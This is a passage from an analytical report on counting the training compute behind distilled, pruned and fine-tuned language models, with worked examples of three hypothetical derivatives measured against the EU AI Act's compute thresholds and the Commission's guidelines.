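DeepSeek and Alibaba used distillation to train models that had already been pre-trained. A developer can also use distillation for pre-training itself, as with Model B. Whether this saves compute overall depends on whose compute the developer counts.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the question at Apple with models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion training tokens. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities, at a temperature of 1, which worked best in their tests. They fitted a formula for the student's loss. Simplified, it is

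student loss = teacher loss + M × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where N is the student's parameter count, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The term in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. M measures how hard the teacher is to imitate and depends on the teacher's loss compared with the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

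The formula predicted results to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it. It is still an approximation, because it implies that no student can have a lower loss than its teacher, and some students in the experiments did.

The team then compared distillation with ordinary training at the same total compute. In the approximate terms of the 6PD formula, the total can include three parts:

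- training the student: 6 × student parameters × student tokens
- running the teacher on the student's text: 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens
- training the teacher: 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens

| Compute included in the comparison | Situation it describes | Which method gives the lower loss |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | The teacher's outputs are already available, or many students share their cost | Distillation, up to a limit that rises with the student's size |
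| Student's training and teacher inference | The teacher already exists, but the developer has to run it | Distillation can win at limited budgets; a larger teacher costs more to run |
| Student's training and teacher's training | The developer trains a teacher and stores its outputs for reuse | Ordinary training |
| All three | The developer trains and runs a teacher for one student | Ordinary training |

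Distillation loses its advantage when training compute is large because the teacher makes errors. With enough data, ordinary training teaches a model to predict text as well as its size allows. A distilled student can do equally well only with an ideal teacher.

A developer who wants one small model and has no teacher will get a better model at any compute budget by training it directly than by training a teacher and distilling it. Distillation can be the better choice if the teacher has other uses. A company that plans to sell access to the teacher anyway, or to make ten students from it, can count only part of the teacher's training compute toward each student. Businesses can reasonably divide the compute this way, but a regulator that did the same would record less compute for a student simply because the same teacher had trained others.

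The study also gives the best way to divide compute among training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. For a student of more than about 10 billion parameters and a budget above roughly 10^25 FLOP, each gets about a third. This is an extrapolation, because training the study's largest model on the most tokens used in the study would take only about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. If it holds, teacher inference takes a substantial share of the compute at the scale of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

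These results concern loss during pre-training on English web text. They do not predict the effect of a short fine-tuning run on reasoning traces, where the student is already pre-trained and the aim is to teach it a particular skill.

### The capacity gap

A better teacher does not always make a better student. As Busbridge and colleagues improved the teacher while keeping the student fixed, the student's loss fell at first, levelled off and eventually rose. Researchers call this the capacity gap. In the formula above, a stronger teacher lowers the first term but raises M, and past some point the increase in M outweighs the drop in the first term.

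A teacher's probabilities can contain distinctions that a small student has too few parameters to reproduce. *TAID* (2025) describes two ways the imitation can go wrong. If the teacher divides its probability among several quite different continuations, the student may spread its own too widely and make poor continuations likely as well, or it may copy only the most likely one and lose the others. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the steps in a strong teacher's reasoning traces may be too complex for a small student to learn from. One remedy is to start with a weaker teacher and switch to stronger ones as the student improves.

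Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's parameter count and training tokens affected the student only through the loss the teacher had reached. A small teacher trained for a long time could therefore produce as good a student as a large one trained briefly. Two teachers with the same loss may have taken very different amounts of compute to train, so a rule that added the teacher's training compute to the student's could give equally capable students different totals.

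*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports the same pattern in longer runs. When teacher and student were each trained on 300 billion tokens, a student taught by a 3.8-billion-parameter model did better on practical tests than one taught by an 8-billion-parameter model. The experiment used only one setting for how much the teacher's outputs counted in the student's training. Teachers weaker than the student also helped in these experiments.

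It is less certain how much the gap matters in practice. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts earlier findings that the strongest teacher's reasoning traces may not be the best choice, but questions whether the usual tests reflect how people would deploy the students. The gap also limits only what a given student can learn. DeepSeek's students were up to several hundred times smaller than R1 by total parameters, and most still improved greatly in mathematics.

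### Three different savings

A developer who calls a distilled model cheaper may mean that it has fewer parameters, was trained on fewer tokens or costs less to run. Running cost does not affect the student's training compute.

A developer saves parameters by choosing a smaller model, whether or not it learns from a teacher. A 7-billion-parameter student needs as much memory, and as much compute per training token, as any other model of that size in the same format. Distillation can make that model more capable, which may let the developer choose a smaller one.

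Distillation can reduce the amount of data a model needs without changing the model's size. Hinton and colleagues trained a speech-recognition network with 85 million parameters on 3% of their data. It classified 44.5% of the test sound frames correctly after ordinary training and 57.0% after training on a teacher's probabilities. The same network reached 58.9% when trained on all the data. But the teacher had already used the full dataset, so only the student needed less data.

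Another of their experiments reduced only the compute needed to run the model. They trained ten such networks on the full data and averaged their predictions, which raised accuracy from 58.9% to 61.1%. A single student with the same number of parameters as each of the ten learned to match the average and reached 60.8%. The student trained on as much data as each of the ten, but using it required running one network instead of ten.

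Mixture-of-experts models also take less compute to run than their size suggests. The largest of the distilled Qwen3 models needs memory for 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token.

Distilling reasoning can make a small model use more compute per problem than a much larger one, because it teaches the small model to write more. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's full responses averaged 711 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, an 8-billion-parameter student that wrote as much as R1 would use about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP per problem, while a 70-billion-parameter model that answered as briefly as GPT-4o would use about 1.0 × 10^14.

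## Adding up the compute behind a derivative

The compute behind a derivative comes from several runs, often at different companies and in different years. It helps to list each run and its compute first, then work out which runs a given rule counts. Keeping these steps separate shows whether people who disagree about a total disagree about the facts or about the rule.

### The entries

| Entry | Estimate in FLOP | What the derivative's developer can know |
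|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 6 × student parameters × training tokens | Can measure it |
| Teacher inference | 2 × teacher parameters × tokens the teacher reads or writes | Can measure it when running the teacher. Through an API, knows the tokens but often not the parameters |
| Discarded samples | 2 × teacher parameters × tokens thrown away | The same, if someone kept the logs |
| Parent's training | 6 × parent parameters × parent's training tokens | Can measure it for a parent of its own, or estimate it if the parent's developer published the size and token count |
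| Teacher's training | 6 × teacher parameters × teacher's training tokens | The same. For a closed model behind an API, usually does not know |
| Failed and exploratory runs | Chip-seconds × speed achieved | Can measure its own, but has to decide which belong to this model |

For a pruned model, the student is whatever remains after the cuts, and its training is the retraining.

A teacher runs without updating its weights, so it performs only two of the six operations per parameter per token in the 6PD formula. If teacher and student process the same tokens, the teacher's inference takes more compute than the student's training when the teacher has more than three times as many parameters. Nvidia's Minitron 8B had a teacher less than twice its size, and teacher inference added about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP to the 4.7 × 10^21 of retraining. Model P is ten times the size of model A or B, so its inference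 takes 3.3 times as much compute as training either one.

On-policy distillation adds a step because the student also generates the text. With P as teacher and a 100-billion-parameter student, each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP for the student to generate, 2 × 10^12 FLOP for P to score and 6 × 10^11 FLOP to train the student. A developer who applied 6PD to the student alone would record about a fifth of the total.

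The figure of two operations per parameter is a little low. Busbridge and colleagues used a longer expression because the short one leaves out part of the attention computation, an omission that matters most for small models processing long texts. The error is usually minor for large models. In their study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben and colleagues give a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of that generation, compared with 3.8 × 10^25 from 6PD.

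Anyone who estimates compute from the training set alone will miss discarded samples, such as a teacher's wrong solutions, which took as much compute per token to generate as the samples that were kept. Generating the kept text can also take substantial compute. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic text for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25% of its pre-training compute, and calls this a relatively extreme case. Epoch AI leaves such generation out of its published estimates of training compute, which matters to anyone comparing those estimates with a legal threshold.

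A rule that counts teachers' training compute has to specify how many generations to include, because P may have learned from text by an older model, which may have learned from another. Sometimes the teacher is still in training when the student learns from it. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth, and Epoch AI notes that one of the smaller models, Maverick, was technically "codistilled", meaning that teacher and student train together. The teacher's pass over the text can then be used to train both models, and its compute should be counted only once.

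Exploratory runs can use more compute than the runs a developer reports. *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on a language model that passes text through the same layers several times, lists about 3,700 GPU-hours for its main reported experiments and about 7,000 for variants and tests left out of the paper. Those were small academic experiments, so the ratio may not hold for a company's large training run, which is too expensive to repeat often.

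### Models A, B and C

Model A's developer retrains 100 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, and P supplies probabilities for the same tokens:

- retraining: 6 × 10^11 × (4 × 10^11) = 2.4 × 10^23
- teacher inference: 2 × 10^12 × (4 × 10^11) = 8 × 10^23
- together: about 1.0 × 10^24
- with P's training (1.2 × 10^26): about 1.2 × 10^26

Smaller items hardly change this. Scoring P's parts on 8 million tokens, as Xu and colleagues did with a smaller model, would take 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP. A search like Nvidia's, with 15 candidates retrained on 1.8 billion tokens each, would add 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP for the candidates and at most 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP for running P as their teacher. But A's developer might not have P's original data and might first train P on 100 billion tokens of its own, as Nvidia did with models from Meta and Mistral. That would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice as much as retraining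 A.

The totals here include all of P's training compute, even though model A keeps only a tenth of P's weights. Those weights got their values while the other nine-tenths were in place, and they could not have been trained separately with a tenth of the compute. Counting only a tenth of P's training would put A's total at about 1.3 × 10^25, above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but far below 10^26.

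Model B starts from random weights and trains on 10 trillion tokens:

- training: 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24
- teacher inference: 2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25
- together: 2.6 × 10^25
- with P's training: about 1.5 × 10^26

Model C's developer tunes an open 30-billion-parameter base on 8 billion tokens that P wrote:

- tuning: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^9) = 1.4 × 10^21
- teacher inference: 2 × 10^12 × (8 × 10^9) = 1.6 × 10^22
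- training the base: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24
- with P's training: about 1.2 × 10^26

These figures assume that C's developer trains it on the text once and keeps everything P generated. Training for three passes would triple the tuning compute and leave the teacher inference compute unchanged. If P generated 16 answers of equal length for every one the developer kept, teacher inference would rise to 2.6 × 10^23, which is 180 times the tuning compute but only a tenth of the compute used to train the base model.

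The next table adds the entries one group at a time. Each column includes everything in the columns to its left.

| | Training steps only | Plus teacher inference | Plus inherited weights | Plus the teacher's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.4 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Model B | 6.0 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Model C | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
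| Above 10^25 | None | B | A and B | A, B and C |
| Above 10^26 | None | None | A | A, B and C |

No model crosses either threshold on its own training steps alone. Model B crosses 10^25 once teacher inference is included, Model A once the inherited weights are included, and Model C only once the teacher's training is included. Model A's total does not change in the last column because its parent and its teacher are the same model, whose training is counted only once.

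The results at 10^26 are sensitive to the estimate of P's training compute, which is only 20% above that threshold. If P's training had taken 20% less compute, A and C would fall just short of 10^26 in the last column, but B would still pass. Differences of that size are common between compute estimates. Erben and colleagues could compare an estimate from parameters with one from hardware records for 23 models, and the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

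Dividing the teacher's compute among several students would change Model B's result in the second column. With the 2 × 10^25 FLOP split equally among six students, each would have a total of 9.3 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold. A regulator can avoid this by counting the teacher's full compute toward every student. The six totals would then add up to more compute than anyone used, but this doesn't matter because a threshold applies to one model at a time.

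### When the teacher's size is unknown

A developer that buys text through an API knows from the bill how many tokens the teacher generated. It usually doesn't know how many parameters the teacher has, and its own hardware records don't cover the teacher's computation, which ran on another company's chips. Erben and colleagues give this as a practical limit on what a rule can require developers to count.

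A rough bound on the teacher's compute is often enough. Suppose C's developer doesn't know how large P is and wants to know whether teacher inference could take C past 10^25 FLOP. The base and the tuning leave C about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP below that threshold. At two operations per parameter for each of 8 billion tokens, the teacher would need about 460 trillion active parameters to use that much, 460 times as many as P has, so the developer can safely conclude that teacher inference doesn't take C past the threshold.

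This method does not work for the teacher's training compute, which may be anywhere from a small fraction of the threshold to many times more. The developer has to rely on what the teacher's owner publishes or on an outsider's estimate. The compute behind bought or downloaded datasets is even harder to estimate because, as Erben and colleagues point out, it is difficult to tell whether a dataset contains text written by a model, let alone which model.

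### Published accounting standards

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, sets out its approach in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute (2024). The brief counts every operation equally, whatever the number format, and accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. It leaves out recomputation, in which the developer saves memory by repeating calculations instead of storing their results. Repeating the whole forward pass would add two operations per parameter to the usual six, so Model B's training could come to 8 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 6 × 10^24 under a rule that counted every operation the chips performed.

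The brief also excludes discarded branches, on the grounds that the final model does not explicitly include information from them. By the same reasoning, the total for a pruned model should include its parent's compute, because the pruned model contains weights from its parent. The Frontier Model Forum does not draw that conclusion. It discusses inherited compute only for developers who combine several separately trained models and train the result further, and it counts all the computation in that case. It does not mention distillation.

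The paper also recommends that if several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the developer should have to report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. If Model A counts as a variant of P, its developer might never have to report it separately. Model B looks more like a foundation model of its own because it started from random weights.

Erben and colleagues build on the brief and, unlike it, cover teacher models. They count a computation toward the total if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on that model's current state.

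| Entry | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | Included, without recomputation | Included |
| Inference by a fixed teacher that supplies probabilities | Not addressed | Included |
| Writing reusable training text | Not addressed | Excluded |
| Inherited weights | Included when several models are combined and trained further | Included; for a model started from several others, the largest total |
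| Teacher's training | Not addressed | Excluded for a fixed teacher, included if the two models train each other |
| Discarded branches | Excluded | Excluded |
| Small items | Approximations may change the total by up to 5% | No detailed tracking for items that together make up less than 20% |

Counted this way, Model A's total would be about 1.2 × 10^26, Model B's 2.6 × 10^25 and Model C's 2.7 × 10^24. The compute spent generating text with P for C would not count, because C's developer could use that text to train any other model. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that improve a model, which suggests that this compute should count.

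Erben and colleagues' distinction between probabilities and text is also less firm than it appears. They count a teacher's probabilities because these supposedly fit one particular student. That is true of on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores what the student has just written. But when P assigns probabilities to human-written text, the result does not depend on the student, and Busbridge and colleagues treat storing such outputs for many students as normal. If the reusability test were applied strictly, B's total would exclude teacher inference and fall back below 10^25. In their annex, Erben and colleagues list distillation among the problems that still need work.

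Casper, Bailey and Schreier, who have proposed principles for accounting for the cost and compute of AI models, address the teacher model more directly. The latest version of their principles names the "distillation loophole", in which a developer could avoid a threshold by distilling a large model into one whose own training run is small. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) raises the same concern.

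Casper, Bailey and Schreier exempt open resources, except for a developer's own recent releases. The 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP for Model C's base would be left out of C's total if another company had released the base, but included if C's developer had recently released it. Without the exception, a company could publish a large model, prune it a week later and count only the retraining.

The exemption helps small developers, who may be unable to check how much compute was used to train an open model, but it makes the total a poorer guide to capability. Erben and colleagues make no such exemption, so the two proposals' totals for Model C differ by a factor of about 150, even before counting P's training.

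### Errors to look for

Double counting happens most easily when the same model is both parent and teacher. Counting P in Model A's total once as parent and again as teacher would give 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the correct figure. Chains of pruned models, such as Mistral's Ministral 3 family, carry the same risk, because each ancestor's cumulative total already includes the compute of those before it. A developer who estimates compute from hardware should also check whether the teacher ran on the same chips as the student, because the chip-hours would then already include the compute used to run the teacher.

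Counting shared training twice can nearly double a derivative's compute total, as DeepSeek's models show. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pre-training V3 and 119,000 for extending the length of text it can handle. DeepSeek built R1 on that base. *DeepSeek-R1* reports about 147,000 more hours for the reinforcement learning of R1 and R1-Zero and for creating the fine-tuning data. Suppose another developer tunes the V3 base on text written by R1. The base took 2.78 million hours and R1 took 2.93 million, but R1's figure already includes the base's. The total for the new model should therefore be 2.93 million hours plus the new work, not 5.7 million.

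Mixture-of-experts models invite a bigger error. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses 37 billion for each token, as *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes, and only the active ones belong in the formula. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the correct estimate is

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using total instead of active parameters gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which would wrongly place V3 above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP using its own formulas.

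DeepSeek's hardware records rule out the mistaken estimate. Pre-training took about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so the correct estimate implies that each chip averaged 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China, and an H100's top speed is close to 10^15 operations per second in a common 16-bit format and about twice that in an 8-bit one. The mistaken estimate would require 6.2 × 10^15, three times the chip's top speed even in the 8-bit format.

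The same rule applies when the teacher is a mixture-of-experts model. R1 has about 21 times as many parameters as the 32-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek distilled from it, but uses only some of them for each token. Generating a token with R1 therefore takes about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP, while training the student on that token takes 1.9 × 10^11. Teacher inference uses less compute than student training in this case, unless the developer discards a lot of R1's output.

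Hardware figures can also correct outside estimates. Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero used a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute, and Erben and colleagues estimated that about 20% of R1's compute went to post-training. DeepSeek later reported that R1-Zero took 512 chips about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours, which is 4% of the GPU-hours used for pre-training. For Epoch AI's estimate to hold, the chips would have had to work about five times as fast as they did in pre-training, which is implausible because the model spends much of its time in reinforcement learning generating answers.

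People also quote the cost of one run as the cost of a model. The usual figure for V3 is $5.576 million, and Casper, Bailey and Schreier use V3's cost as an example in their discussion of accounting. DeepSeek's report calculates the figure from 2,788,000 GPU-hours, including 5,000 for post-training, at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek states that this covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and trial experiments on designs, methods and data. It would also exclude the training of any other model that supplied V3 with text, because the sum includes only stages of V3's own training.

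The figure is therefore accurate for what it describes but too low for the whole project, by an amount DeepSeek has not published. The gap is easier to see for R1, whose additional 147,000 hours cost about $294,000 at the same rental rate, while the full sequence from the start of V3's pre-training cost about $5.9 million. Treating the smaller number as the cost of R1 would leave out 95% of the hours used to produce it.

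*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, gives elapsed time for its 32-billion-parameter version instead of a single dollar figure, partly for this reason. Its developers say they had to run several post-training experiments, especially for reinforcement learning, to find settings that suited each base model. For one stage, they tried a range of learning rates, which control how far each update moves the weights, in a set of runs that took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job. Under the Frontier Model Forum's approach, only the run whose weights they kept would count.

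## How the European Union counts derivatives

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This total can include more than one training run. Under Recital 111, in the Act's introductory text, it includes computation from any activity before deployment that is intended to make the model more capable, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Neither provision mentions pruning or distillation.

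The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a general rule that providers should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". An annex lists what they should include and what they may leave out. Before adding up the compute, a provider has to establish whether the derivative is a separate model.

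### Whether a derivative is a separate model

Under paragraph 23 of the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. Anything the same provider or a contractor working on its behalf later develops from that run, before or after release, is still the same model. The Commission chose this broad definition because techniques such as distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

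If P's provider makes Model A, then A is legally a version of P. A's own compute doesn't matter, because P is already above the threshold. The provider has to assess and reduce A's systemic risks and keep A secure, as it does for every other version of P.

The European Commission defends this approach in a 2026 FAQ. Companies often make small changes to a model after releasing it, or train it further in more significant ways and market the result under a new name. Because the technology is still developing, it is hard to define which changes should create a distinct model. For now, the Commission therefore treats all versions that descend from one large pre-training run by one provider as the same model.

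This can also delay a provider's duties. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the FAQ, the later deadline may also apply to a new release if it is a version of one of those models. If P was on the market before the 2025 date, its provider could release Model A today and have until 2 August 2027 to comply for both.

Model B is harder to classify. Paragraph 23 mentions distillation as one way a provider may develop "a model", which suggests that a student could belong to its teacher's lifecycle. But a footnote defines the large pre-training run as the foundational run that builds the model's general capabilities using a large amount of data. B's training from random weights on 10 trillion tokens fits that definition. The Commission has not settled whether a model can descend from another through outputs alone, so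 it is unclear whether B descends from P's run.

The more workable reading is that a model descends from another by inheriting its weights, not by training on its outputs. If training on outputs were enough, Model C would descend from two pre-training runs, its base's and P's, and could belong to two models at once. The annex also allows for a distillation teacher that is a different model from the one under assessment. Neither point is conclusive, and a provider of such a model would be wise to ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If B is a version of P, it carries P's systemic-risk duties regardless of its own compute; otherwise, whether it has such duties depends on its own total.

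### What the total includes

| Compute | Commission's treatment | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's own weights | Included | 119 |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Included, with discarded samples | 120 |
| Training weights that the model reuses or merges | Included | 121 |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | May be left out | 122 |
| Training a distillation teacher | May be left out | 122 |
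| Evaluations, exploratory research and recomputation to save memory | May be left out | 122 |
| Running a teacher to obtain probabilities for existing text | Not stated | None |

In the guidelines' example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. It has to count the compute for all 100, including the 90 it discarded, because it needed them to find the 10. This makes little difference for Model C, whose developer would have to generate about 450 answers for each one it kept before the total, including the base model's training, reached 10^25 FLOP.

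The exemption for public data could matter more. The Commission exempts this data because it may be impossible to distinguish public synthetic data from other public data. But the exemption applies regardless of who published the data or when. A company could publish a dataset generated by its own model, train another model on it, and leave the compute used to generate the data out of the total, even though it would know where the data came from.

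The guidelines don't mention pruning, but paragraph 121 covers the integration of existing weights, for example by using them to initialise a model. A pruned model starts from its parent's surviving weights, so the parent's training compute counts towards its total. The Commission does not specify whether all of that compute counts when a model keeps only a tenth of the weights. Model A exceeds the EU threshold either way, since even a tenth of P's training compute is enough to put its total above it.

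Because P is also A's teacher, A's developer might try to exclude P's training compute from the total under paragraph 122, which lets providers leave out the compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation", where "parent" means teacher. The exemption applies even if the teacher is the model being assessed.

That argument would exempt too much. If a model learned from its own outputs, its developer could leave the model's own pre-training out of the total. Developers could also avoid paragraph 121 for almost any pruned model, because they often use the parent as the teacher during retraining. The two paragraphs are consistent if the exemption covers P only as a teacher. The developer then doesn't have to count P's training compute just because P supplied probabilities, but still has to count it because A contains P's weights.

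The rule therefore treats reusing a model's weights differently from training on its outputs. A and B have the same number of parameters, and both learn from P. Making B takes about 25 times as much new compute as making A, including the compute for running P. Yet A's legal total is more than four times B's, because P's 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP count only toward A's total. The Commission gives no reason for leaving out the teacher's training, but doing so spares developers from having to find out how much compute went into another company's closed model.

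DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the guidelines to mean that distilled or quantised variants carry the original model's compute. This is correct for quantised models, which keep the original's weights, and for distilled models that start from those weights. In practice, the result is the same for any variant that counts as a version of the original under paragraph 23. But the interpretation is wrong for a separate student model that starts from random weights, because paragraph 122 excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A lawyer advising on a distilled model therefore needs to ask where its initial weights came from.

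### Model B and the teacher's probabilities

If B is a separate model, it exceeds the threshold only if the 2 × 10^25 FLOP for running P is added to the 6 × 10^24 FLOP for B's own training. Whether to count the compute for running P is the only question in the table that the Commission has not settled.

The guidelines give good reasons to count the compute used to run P. P's probabilities affect every update to B's weights, and the annex requires providers to include any compute that directly contributes to updates. Paragraph 122 excludes the compute used to train a teacher but not the compute used to run one. The Commission's 2026 FAQ also defines synthetic data broadly, as training data created artificially by algorithms, including other models. P's probabilities could fit that definition even when people wrote the text.

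However, paragraph 120 concerns generated samples that a developer keeps or discards, which poorly describes the probabilities a teacher model assigns to human-written text. The exclusions in paragraph 122 are only examples, so teacher inference may not count even though it isn't listed there.

The arguments for counting are stronger, mainly because the general rule about capabilities applies whether or not the probabilities are synthetic data. Erben and colleagues also count a fixed teacher's probabilities. On this reading, B's total is 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP and its provider must notify the Commission. But the guidelines do not state this outright, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

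The permitted 30% error is too small to move either total across the threshold. Subtracting 30% from 2.6 × 10^25 gives 1.8 × 10^25, and adding 30% to 6 × 10^24 gives 7.8 × 10^24. The margin matters for totals closer to the threshold. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Providers have to document their assumptions and uncertainties, and a notification has to describe how they reached the estimate.

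A developer could avoid the dispute by using less text. Each training token takes 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP when P's inference is included, so a student of B's size could train on up to about 3.8 trillion tokens and stay below 10^25. The developer could also try to rely on the exemption for public data by using published probabilities. Ten probabilities for each of B's 10 trillion tokens, at six bytes each, would fill about 600 terabytes, which would be expensive but possible to host.

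The EU's lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, raises fewer problems. For models without systemic risk, the annex uses a narrower measure, covering only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Models A and B exceed the threshold on their own training. C's tuning is far below it, at 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, although C's base model had passed the threshold long before C's developer downloaded it.

### The one-third test for outsiders

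When someone other than the original provider changes a model, the guidelines call that person or company a downstream modifier. A modifier becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of a significant change, the Commission uses this test:

modification compute > 1/3 × original model's training compute

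If the modifier cannot reasonably know or estimate the original model's compute, a fixed threshold applies instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) otherwise.

| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | P | The open 30-billion-parameter base |
| Original's training compute | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
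| One-third threshold | 4 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^23 |
| Retraining or tuning | 2.4 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^21 |
| With teacher inference | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| Fallback, if the original's compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

Models A and C fall far below the one-third threshold, A by a factor of nearly 40 even if teacher inference is counted, and C by a factor of more than 50. They also fall below the fallback values, but by less. C's developer could exceed its fallback by generating many answers and discarding most of them, if the generation counted. But the base is not a systemic-risk model, so the narrower measure applies, and that measure does not clearly include generating text. C's developer would also have no reason to use the fallback, since the base's size and token count are public.

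An outsider who makes Model A would therefore normally have no provider duties, even though A's cumulative compute is 12 times the systemic-risk threshold. Paragraph 121 sets out how much compute counts toward a model, but whether a modifier is responsible for the model depends on the one-third test. P's provider is still responsible for P, but the guidelines expressly treat changes by other actors differently from the provider's own versions.

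The Commission justifies a relative threshold on the grounds that the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. This assumes the modified model is about as large as the original. Tuning all of P on 6.7 trillion tokens would take 4 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to reach the threshold. If a developer first pruned P to a tenth of its size, reaching the threshold would take about 67 trillion tokens of retraining, or about 15 trillion if the compute used to run P as the teacher also counts. Pruning therefore makes the threshold much harder to reach, even though removing 90% of a model changes it more than most fine-tuning does.

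The Commission could still treat A's maker as a provider, because the one-third test is only an indication and the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. Removing 90% of the parameters could change the model's capabilities significantly even with little retraining. However, the Commission states the test more firmly in its general FAQ, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A company that relied on the FAQ would have reason to complain if the Commission applied a stricter test.

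If A's maker became a provider, the Commission would presume that A has high-impact capabilities because P does. The maker would have to notify the Commission and take on the full systemic-risk duties. It could limit its technical documentation to the modification, including any new training data.

Model B does not fit the test, because its developer changes none of P's weights. The outsider who trains B is the provider of a new model. If B were called a modification of P, its developer would escape duties that apply to anyone who trains a similar model without a teacher, because even 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP is less than a third of P's training compute. That would be an odd result for a model with its own pre-training run.

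The test also leaves a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another continues the training with 2 × 10^24, the cumulative total is 1.1 × 10^25. But the modification used only 22% of the original's compute, so the second company would not normally be a provider, and the first company's model never crossed the threshold. This can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the guidelines do not address it.

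If P's provider clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds P into a system and sells it there counts as P's provider and becomes responsible for the original model, regardless of the one-third test. The guidelines don't say whether this also applies to a company that prunes the model first, so the modifier rules may not protect a developer who prunes a model whose provider has excluded the EU.

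Combining these rules gives the following results:

| | Made by P's own provider | Made by an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | A version of P, with P's systemic-risk duties | Total of about 1.2 × 10^26, but the modifier normally has no provider duties |
| Model B | Either a version of P or a separate model; if separate, the same result as for an outsider | A new model. Above 10^25 if teacher inference counts, otherwise below |
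| Model C | Normally no provider duties, unless the company also trained the base. In that case C is a version of the base | Total of about 2.7 × 10^24, and the modifier normally has no provider duties |

### Contesting the presumption

Suppose B's total is 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Its provider can still argue, when notifying the Commission, that B lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The provider bears the burden of proof and would need evidence such as benchmark results or forecasts based on scaling laws. The systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission decides. Safeguards are not a valid argument, because they reduce a model's risks without changing its capabilities.

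This procedure suits derivatives that are less capable than their compute suggests. But the Commission also considers how far a model's total compute exceeds the threshold, which would count against a heavily pruned model. If A's maker were a provider, it would have to explain a total that is 12 times the threshold, mostly because of P's training. P's own provider probably can't have A declassified while P keeps its status, because A and P are legally one model.

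### Designation below 10^25

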